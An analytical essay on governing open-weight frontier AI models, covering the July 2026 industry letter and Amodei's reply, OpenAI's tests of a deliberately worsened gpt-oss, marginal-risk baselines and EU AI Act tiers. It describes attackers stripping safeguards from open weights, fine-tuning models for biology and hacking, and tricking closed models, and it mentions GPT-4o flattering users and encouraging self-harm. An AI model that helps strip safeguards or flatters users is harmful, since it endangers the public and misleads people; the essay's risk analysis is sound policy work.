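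The letter's requests are mild: more computing for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, and nothing in the text opposes mandatory testing. Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter also doesn't mention China or Moonshot. A company could therefore sign it and still lobby for tests of every frontier model, or for action against a particular Chinese developer.

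### Amodei's three requests

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In his view, stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most. One is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States has, which it could do in secret. The other is that someone uses a capable model for a cyberattack or biological attack, which legitimate American businesses are unlikely to do. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

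He asked for three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, so Amodei expects that it cannot train stronger models than America's without foreign ones.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but not past it.
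- **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through tests before release for cyber and biological risks and for signs that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. He welcomed proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also wants the testing to be global, which would require China's agreement.

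Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and he endorsed targeted measures on distillation. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. As a counterexample, he cited biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

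The two sides disagree most about testing, although the letter barely discusses it. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters or restrict who uses it. An open developer can do neither, so a realistic test would have to examine its model without safeguards. An open model and an equally capable closed model could then get different results, and the test would in effect ban the strongest open models, even though nobody had asked for a ban. Amodei answers that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research on training methods that may make them safer.

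### The score by type

The table compares the signatures with the predictions for each type. "First day" means the company is among the original 25, and "later" means it appears only on the final list.

| Type | Signatures | Fit with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier | Meta on the first day; OpenAI, Google and SpaceX later; Anthropic never | Poor on signatures, better on policy requests |
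| Open frontier | Mistral on the first day; no Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba | Good, but from one borderline case |
| Closed non-frontier | Cohere later | Unclear, since the letter has no thresholds for small firms |
| Open non-frontier | Nvidia on the first day; EleutherAI later; no Ai2 | Fairly good, since the letter asks for computing for researchers |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia on the first day; AMD and Intel later | Good |
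| Cloud providers | Microsoft on the first day; Google and Amazon later; no Oracle | Good |

Chipmakers fit the expected rhetoric best. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia again says in the announcement that the world needs both closed and open models. Microsoft also fits the expected rhetoric. The news site The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to models through their own services, and that many of the letter's backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

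Start-ups also behaved as expected. On the day of the letter, nearly 200 of them urged President Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, was unusually frank about his company's interest when he told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

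Meta's signature fits its advertising business and its history with Llama, but on 24 July its strongest model, Muse Spark, was still closed. By type, Meta was therefore a closed frontier developer taking the position expected of an open one. It returned to open releases less than three weeks later, so its plans probably predicted its position better than its type did.

The open frontier row is nearly empty because the Chinese developers, which had the most at stake, did not sign. The letter's title is about American leadership, and they may not have been asked. Foreign companies could sign, since Mistral, Siemens and the Japanese developer Sakana AI all did. In the lower half of the grid, Cohere's signature counts slightly against the idea that sellers of closed models resent free ones, although Cohere also publishes some weights. Ai2 did not sign, even though it publishes more of its models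 than almost anyone. Its absence could mean that it disagreed with the letter, or only that it did not reply to an invitation.

### Three signatures that need explaining

OpenAI sells closed models, and two days before it signed the letter it was in the news for warning about open ones. OpenAI signed partly because the letter required little change from it. It had already published the weights of gpt-oss, and its spokesperson's statements on 22 July were compatible with most of the letter.

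Forlini suggests that a closed developer may defend even its open competitors to limit the government's power to decide which models people may use, an interest the predictions leave out. A government that can ban Kimi K3 can also delay OpenAI's next model. In June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's two strongest models off the market, and OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

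OpenAI's reported lobbying looks more like the original prediction. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* describes both companies pressing for government reviews to also cover Meta and SpaceX's AI division, and warning about Chinese open models. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the two were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. If these reports are right, OpenAI's lobbying fits its type even though its signature doesn't, and the lobbying is the better test of the prediction.

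Reports about whether Google signed the letter conflict mainly because they date from different days. Google was not on the list of signatories on 24 July, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it signed over the following weekend after originally abstaining. The final list includes it. Google has interests on both sides because it sells closed models but also publishes the open-weight Gemma models and rents out computers.

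Google's signature also shows that the letter commits its signatories to little. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that ten days before the letter appeared, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test frontier models before release. The reviews would start as voluntary and could later become binding. This proposal is close to the third request made by Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, did not sign the letter.

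Amazon is the clearest example of why a company's commercial interests are a poor guide to whether it would sign. On 26 July, when Amazon had not yet signed, IT之家 repeated Forbes' explanation that it was Anthropic's largest investor and so had a commercial reason to stay away. Amazon signed within two days, though its stake had not changed. Its commercial interests could equally explain why it signed. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion more in Anthropic, with an option on a further $20 billion, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's computing. Amazon therefore earns money from Anthropic by renting it computers as well as by owning a stake, and it can rent the same kind of computers to people running open models.

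### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture long before the letter. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he described the company's capture strategy as "based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. In March 2026 he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring project, reports that he also acknowledged that the motive might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

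He dropped that caution in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes him as writing that Anthropic would not stop until it could "kneecap open source".

Amodei first answered for Anthropic by stating that it had never sought a ban. In August he added on X that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks replied by attacking the idea of any AI agency, comparing it to the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China.

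The exemptions are a good answer for small firms. They don't help Moonshot or other developers that publish weights near the frontier, whose models are the open ones that compete most directly with Anthropic's. Sacks is wrong if he means that Anthropic publicly asked for a ban, but mandatory testing before release is fairly close to the permission he described in March if a failed test can block a release. Whether that would be capture depends on whether the tests would do the public more good than harm, which neither man estimated.

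Kahn sides with Amodei and notes that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison addresses the worry about competition better than the worry about China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with Chinese ones. He separately replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones.

Sacks also takes the side one would expect given his interests as a venture capitalist, but this is no better a reason to dismiss his argument than Anthropic's revenue is to dismiss Amodei's.

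### What the signatures reveal about motives

Signing took a company almost no effort, while staying off the list became embarrassing once most of the industry was on it. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the companies that had not signed were far more interesting than those that had. OpenAI and Google may have signed out of conviction or to avoid bad publicity. The list leaves out anyone who declined an invitation, so nobody can work out what share of each type of developer supported the letter.

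Anthropic gave up more by refusing to sign, but a company would refuse whether it sincerely feared the spread of dangerous models or wanted to protect its prices. Bill Gurley, an investor at the venture-capital firm Benchmark, saw only the commercial motive. The Next Web replies that Amodei had held the same view for years, though it also calls that view extremely convenient.

The same article finds a possible inconsistency in Anthropic's position. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other models already offered the capability at issue. That objection is much like the case against restricting open weights. But Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model it controls, and a developer can consistently ask for that while opposing the publication of weights.

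Anthropic's position on a Massachusetts bill is better evidence of its motives than the letter is. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions, according to Axios. The two companies belong to the same type and have similar commercial interests, yet Anthropic supported stricter duties that would also bind itself. Either conviction or a strategy of selling to customers who value caution would explain the difference.

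A blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models would have tested the signatories harder, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that the United States had not imposed one by mid-October. OpenAI has therefore never had to show whether it would fight a ban that removed some of its cheapest competitors from the American market.

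## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the evidence on open-weight risk

The companies that signed the July letter and Amodei, who did not, disagreed about how dangerous capable open weights are, but both argued mostly from general principles. A year earlier, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, OpenAI had trained copies of the model that were deliberately made more dangerous and measured how much they could help an attacker. OpenAI is a closed frontier developer, but with gpt-oss it released open weights, as Moonshot and Meta have done. The release is therefore a good case for judging whether the duties of open frontier developers should be heavier than, lighter than or the same as those of closed ones.

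### How OpenAI tested a worsened gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that refusal rates describe only the version the developer publishes. Users can remove the safeguards from open weights, and some may then train the model further for a harmful purpose. OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues work, therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further in either biology or hacking. It has not released the resulting models.

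The test assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. If even that attacker gained little from the release, an amateur would presumably gain less.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether a version of gpt-oss modified to be more dangerous would reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be much more capable in biology than the open models already available.

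OpenAI compared the worsened model with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged below High. It switched off o3's refusals for the biology tests to approximate the most help an attacker could get by tricking it. The table gives the biology scores in per cent. OpenAI calculated the expert baseline differently from test to test, so the last column is only a rough guide.

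| Test | Worsened gpt-oss | o3 without refusals | Best of the three open models | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen 3 Thinking) | 20 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4 |

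On the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, the worsened gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3. Zhang cites this gap as a sign of how close open models have come to closed ones. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss did one point better than o3, but o3 is ahead in both their own scores and the model card. The difference is probably too small to matter either way, since some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

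The lab protocols matter more to the verdict. On published protocols, the worsened gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 and about 26 below the experts. According to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, the closed o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. OpenAI's judgement that both o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore seems to have depended heavily on one kind of question.

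SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the version of gpt-oss that had been made more dangerous did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Extra training helped much less with hacking. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden string of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, every model failed every task unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at a professional puzzle to have a 75% chance of solving it. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not someone searching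 published code for weaknesses.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. The hacking results in particular are a poor guide to later models. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed time and tools badly, and developers have since worked hard on those weaknesses.

### What outside reviewers could check

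OpenAI showed an early draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones; OpenAI counted nine. The review made the test harder to pass. After hearing from the reviewers, OpenAI added training on faulty lab protocols, the model's weakest area, and wrote the test with unpublished protocols, so a model could not have found the answers online.

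METR worked within narrow limits. It was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model, and recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could act on them within 14 business days. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI only partly adopted one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but cannot check the thresholds. A law that let each developer set its own thresholds in private would have the same weakness.

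Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, go further and describe OpenAI's approach as based on "a moving target" and made without external oversight. That is a little unfair to the reviewers, though none of them could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. By disclosing its method, OpenAI exposed itself to more criticism than companies that disclosed nothing about theirs.

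### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Marginal risk therefore depends on which existing models and other tools attackers would otherwise use.

Suppose 10,000 amateurs a year try to break into hospital computers, and 190 succeed with the help of a new open model. The table shows how many of those successes the release adds under four assumptions about what the amateurs would have used instead.

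| What attackers would otherwise use | Successes without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 100 | 90 |
| A closed model whose safeguards hold | 110 | 80 |
| The best existing open model | 180 | 10 |
| A stronger closed model whose safeguards fail | 200 | 0 |

The new model is the same in every row, but a critic can choose a row that makes it responsible for 90 break-ins, and its developer can choose one that makes it harmless. OpenAI's comparison with o3 resembles the last row, because OpenAI assumed that an attacker could get full use of the closed model. If o3's safeguards mostly held, that comparison made gpt-oss look safer than it was.

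OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the worsened version of gpt-oss beat by 7 points on tacit knowledge. While OpenAI was still testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and the worsened version's lead over the best open model shrank to 1.1 points. This made the release easier to justify, even though gpt-oss was no less capable. The comparison probably still overstated the lead, because OpenAI gave the three Chinese models no extra training or web access.

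A series of releases can therefore raise the total risk a great deal even if each adds little. If R₀ is the risk at the start and mᵢ is the marginal risk of release number i, the risk after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

In the hospital example, suppose a regulator permits any model that adds no more than 10 break-ins a year to the number possible with the best open model so far. If ten developers in turn publish models that each add exactly 10, all ten models pass, and yearly break-ins rise from 180 to 280. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

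A regulator could instead fix the baseline at 180 and allow a total rise of 50. The sixth developer would then fail, although its model adds no more than each of the first five did. That seems unfair, and the limit achieves little if other developers publish equally capable models abroad. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one developer that cannot influence the others. A government that can bind every developer, or governments acting together, should care more about the total, because otherwise the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone else.

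In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. Zhang notes that the NTIA and Britain's AISI have both recognised restricting releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it. The NTIA report predates DeepSeek-R1 and the hacking abilities that led Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to some models in 2026, so its finding on the evidence is out of date, though its method may still be sound.

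### The evidence by late 2026

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models to show that developers can't withdraw a model once they publish its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose weights were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

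Seven months after OpenAI described its method, gpt-oss still appeared to be the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had publicly reported testing a version deliberately made more dangerous before release.

Casper and colleagues also report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that people misuse open weights, but it only weakly supports special duties for frontier developers, because an image model can be used this way even if its general capability is far below the frontier.

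A different result supports stricter requirements for developers of stronger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested two families of open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking tasks. They compared each published model with a version whose safeguards they had removed. Removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in larger models.

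Lasting safeguards would weaken the argument for special rules, but Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. One promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a user cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. Some studies have found this works well in biology. OpenAI tried it with gpt-oss, cutting several biology sources by about half, and saw no clear effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. The method's success may depend on how thoroughly a developer filters the data. Filtering also does little to stop a user from giving the model the missing information, for example in a textbook.

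Tse and colleagues tried to turn such evidence into release rules in their November 2026 framework. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green.** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights with documentation and ordinary precautions.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as releasing the model in stages or giving access only to vetted researchers.
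- **Red.** The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They also want an open model to leave the green zone at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and its developer cannot intervene. Developers should weigh these risks against society's ability to absorb the harm, which open models may improve by helping defenders. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with secure hospitals but not in one without them, though weights published in the first country would reach the second within minutes.

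Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of these factors rather than a numerical score, and OpenAI used a similar term when METR asked for its criteria. Outsiders could be unable to check the result even if a developer applies the framework sincerely.

The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches it should get standard tests, and one well below it should get simplified tests. This spares developers such as Ai2 needless work. But it brings back the moving baseline, since a model that needs standard tests today might need only simplified ones in two years because closed models have improved, even though it is just as dangerous. The red lines correct for this if developers keep them fixed.

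Z.ai, which co-produced the framework, is itself an open developer near the frontier. Supporting suspended releases went somewhat against its commercial interest, though it was recommending an industry practice, not a law. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

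### Heavier duties because release is final

On this view, open frontier developers should do more before release because they can do little afterwards. Suppose a flaw in a model leads to one serious incident a week. A closed developer that fixes it after two weeks has allowed two incidents. If attackers keep using an open copy for two years, the same flaw leads to about a hundred. An equally likely mistake therefore does far more harm when the model is open, which justifies more effort to prevent it.

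An open developer also cannot learn from misuse the way a closed one can. A company that hosts its model may notice a customer planning an attack, close the account and improve its filters before the next attempt. An open developer may hear of an attack only from the news, and may not learn that its model was involved. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that no developer can enforce safeguards once people have downloaded the weights. Its example is GLM-5.2, which was close to the best closed models in capability but far behind them on safety. Some open developers also seem to put little effort into the safeguards they could include. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay, argues that many have built few significant ones.

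One reply is that closed developers have less control than this suggests. Users also trick closed models into answering requests they are meant to refuse, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers can override safeguards when a developer lets them fine-tune a hosted model. The difference between open and closed is then one of degree, but it is still large because a closed developer that discovers the problem can act on it.

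A second reply is that the model is only one barrier among several. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists others, including banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. This is a good answer for biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. It is weaker for hacking, where a capable model and a computer are most of what an attacker needs. The case for heavier duties therefore seems stronger for hacking than for biology at a given level of capability, although a successful biological attack could be much worse.

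The evidence that open weights increase risk is even weaker for the danger that a model escapes human control. Tse and colleagues leave that danger out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### Lighter duties because openness has benefits and hosting rules don't fit

The argument for lighter duties begins with the benefits society would lose if frontier developers stopped publishing weights. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's internal workings, which a programming interface does not give. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent research on a model close to the frontier. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, and hospitals can use one without sending patients' records to another company. AI Frontiers also argues, as the July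 letter did, that open models keep customers from depending on a few suppliers.

These benefits don't automatically outweigh the risks. A researcher can learn a great deal from a year-old model, and a hospital may not need the most capable one. The added benefit of a release, like its added risk, depends on which models are already available. If gpt-oss added little danger because Kimi K2 already existed, it also added less for researchers who could have used Kimi K2. It was still useful to American companies that preferred not to use Chinese models, and to anyone who needed a model small enough to run on a single high-end chip.

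AI Frontiers also argues that restrictions need confident evidence of harm, and that even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. The second claim was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not show that the model would help them, but if a developer waits for proof of harm before restricting an open model, it will be too late to withdraw the copies already downloaded.

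The complaint about rules written for hosted services is harder to answer. A hosting company can verify its customers' identities, filter their requests and monitor how they use the model. Tse and colleagues found that an earlier framework for frontier AI relied on all three measures for its middle zone, and that a developer can't apply any of them once it publishes the weights. A law requiring every frontier developer to monitor its users would look neutral but would in effect ban open weights. The EU exempts open models below its top tier, which shows that lawmakers can treat them separately.

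But this argument supports removing only the duties that an open developer cannot perform. Such a developer can still test a model before release, protect the weights until then and document the results. AI Frontiers accepts this and would have governments require, if necessary, outside tests, the sharing of results with bodies such as AISI, and a written explanation of the decision to release.

Several American states have considered making frontier developers liable for what other people do with their models, and AI Frontiers argues that open developers would have no clear way to comply. One proposed solution is a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect a developer from liability for other people's misuse if it took specified steps before release. The steps could be the ones AI Frontiers already accepts. A developer would then know in advance what it had to do, and a court would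 not have to decide years later whether it had been careful enough.

The value of a safe harbour would depend on its conditions. If it had required only that a developer test a worsened version of its model and invite outside comment, OpenAI would have qualified without disclosing its pass mark. If the conditions included expensive audits, Meta could afford them more easily than a start-up could, so lawmakers might require audits only for models above some level of capability. Someone harmed by a protected model might also find that no one able to pay was liable, which is a reason to pair the safe harbour with insurance or a compensation fund.

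### Equal duties set by testing

Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass the same tests. The idea is attractive because lawmakers would only have to decide how much risk to accept, without deciding in advance which type of developer is more dangerous.

Equal treatment can mean applying the same limit to the help an attacker could actually get from each model, though, or testing every model in the same way. Suppose a test scores the help that a determined attacker gets from a model on a scale from 0 to 100, and the law blocks any model above 20. A closed model would score 40 without safeguards, but its filters and account bans reduce that to 10. An open model scores 25 because a determined attacker can remove its safeguards. The open model is therefore blocked even though it is weaker than the closed one, which passes. If the regulator tested both without safeguards,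 both would fail. If it tested both as published, the open one might pass by refusing to answer.

Testing each model under the conditions an attacker would face is the most sensible of these. It sets a stricter capability limit for open models based on risk, and an open developer that invented lasting safeguards would get credit for them. The same principle should apply to closed developers. If customers can fine-tune a hosted model, the regulator should test it after fine-tuning, and if theft of the weights is plausible, the regulator should account for that too.

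The main weakness is in the tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) shows through several case studies that tests can make safeguards appear more durable than they are. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang adds that developers are often vague about which attacker they have in mind, and recommends specifying the attacker's skills, money and time before testing. OpenAI did describe its attacker, but it did not ask METR to consider, for example, a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result for others to build on.

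If tests cannot prove that a model is safe, how a regulator treats doubtful results matters more than where it sets the pass mark. A regulator can let a closed developer release a borderline model to a few customers and watch what happens. With open weights, it has to decide once, before release. So even under identical standards, an open frontier developer should need stronger evidence before release and have fewer duties afterward than a closed one. The evidence from gpt-oss fits this arrangement better than it fits uniformly heavier or lighter rules, because OpenAI could test the models but could not monitor their use after release.

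### Release rules that tighten with capability

Several proposals would apply stricter conditions as models improve, so lawmakers would not have to set the same duties for all open models. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release most models openly but meet further conditions for more advanced ones. Some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. In their earlier report, they compare this with the UK Biobank, which gives medical data to approved researchers who agree to protect it. They also suggest secure environments where researchers can experiment on a model without taking the weights away.

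Such access keeps many of the research benefits but fewer of the competitive ones, since a start-up cannot build a product on weights it may use only for approved studies. If one approved researcher leaks the weights, the model becomes as public as gpt-oss. Medical databases can leak in the same way, but unlike a stolen database, leaked weights could help someone attack a hospital.

All frontier developers would also need to use the same capability tiers. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues use this contrast to argue for shared standards. General benchmarks don't reliably measure how much a model can help with weapons, so R1 may have been the less dangerous of the two, but outsiders could not tell without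 a common test.

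## The EU AI Act: an exemption for open models that ends at the top tier

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied the same capability threshold to all frontier developers. Developers of general-purpose models have a basic set of duties, and those whose models are above the threshold also have safety duties. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the basic duties, but only if their models are below the threshold. The Act is the only major law in force that uses both capability and openness to decide what a developer must do.

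The Act leaves several key terms vague, and most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission is the EU's executive and enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. Its guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

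### From 10^23 operations to 10^25

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Nobody can list all the tasks in advance, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much computing. The rule has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold still counts if it is unusually versatile.

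The top tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run begins.

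A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast test results. It cannot base its case on the model's safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that somebody must keep assessing. The safety duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties lapse, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

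The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that changes over time, which partly corrects for the age of the threshold. A new model no better than GPT-4 would exceed the threshold if it took as much computing to train, but its developer would have a good case for leaving the top tier.

A very capable model can also fall below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The extra duties then apply only if the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, which it can do on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties start when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

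The Commission's power to designate models matters most for open frontier developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, is almost certainly below the compute threshold despite its high test scores. Unless the Commission designates it, the EU's rules put this near-frontier model in the same tier as one with a billion parameters.

The rules for counting operations make such cases more likely. A developer that trains a model on another model's answers must normally count the operations used to generate those answers, unless the answers are publicly accessible, but not the operations used to train the other model. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 operations to generate answers with a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, then 6 × 10^24 to train a new model on them. The new model's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with twenty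 times the threshold amount.

### One model in four positions

Suppose a start-up in Seoul trains a model that writes text and offers it in Europe. It could train the model with 6 × 10^24 operations or with 2 × 10^25, and either sell access or publish the weights under a qualifying licence. The table lists the start-up's duties in each case, following the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Closed, 6 × 10^24 | Open, 6 × 10^24 | Closed, 2 × 10^25 | Open, 2 × 10^25 |
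|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
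| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect the model and its computers from theft and attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Publishing the weights cuts the start-up's duties from five to two if its model is below the top tier, but doesn't change them if the model is in the top tier. Moving into the top tier therefore adds five duties for a closed model and eight for an open one.

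The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But published weights don't reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so open developers still need a copyright policy and a data summary.

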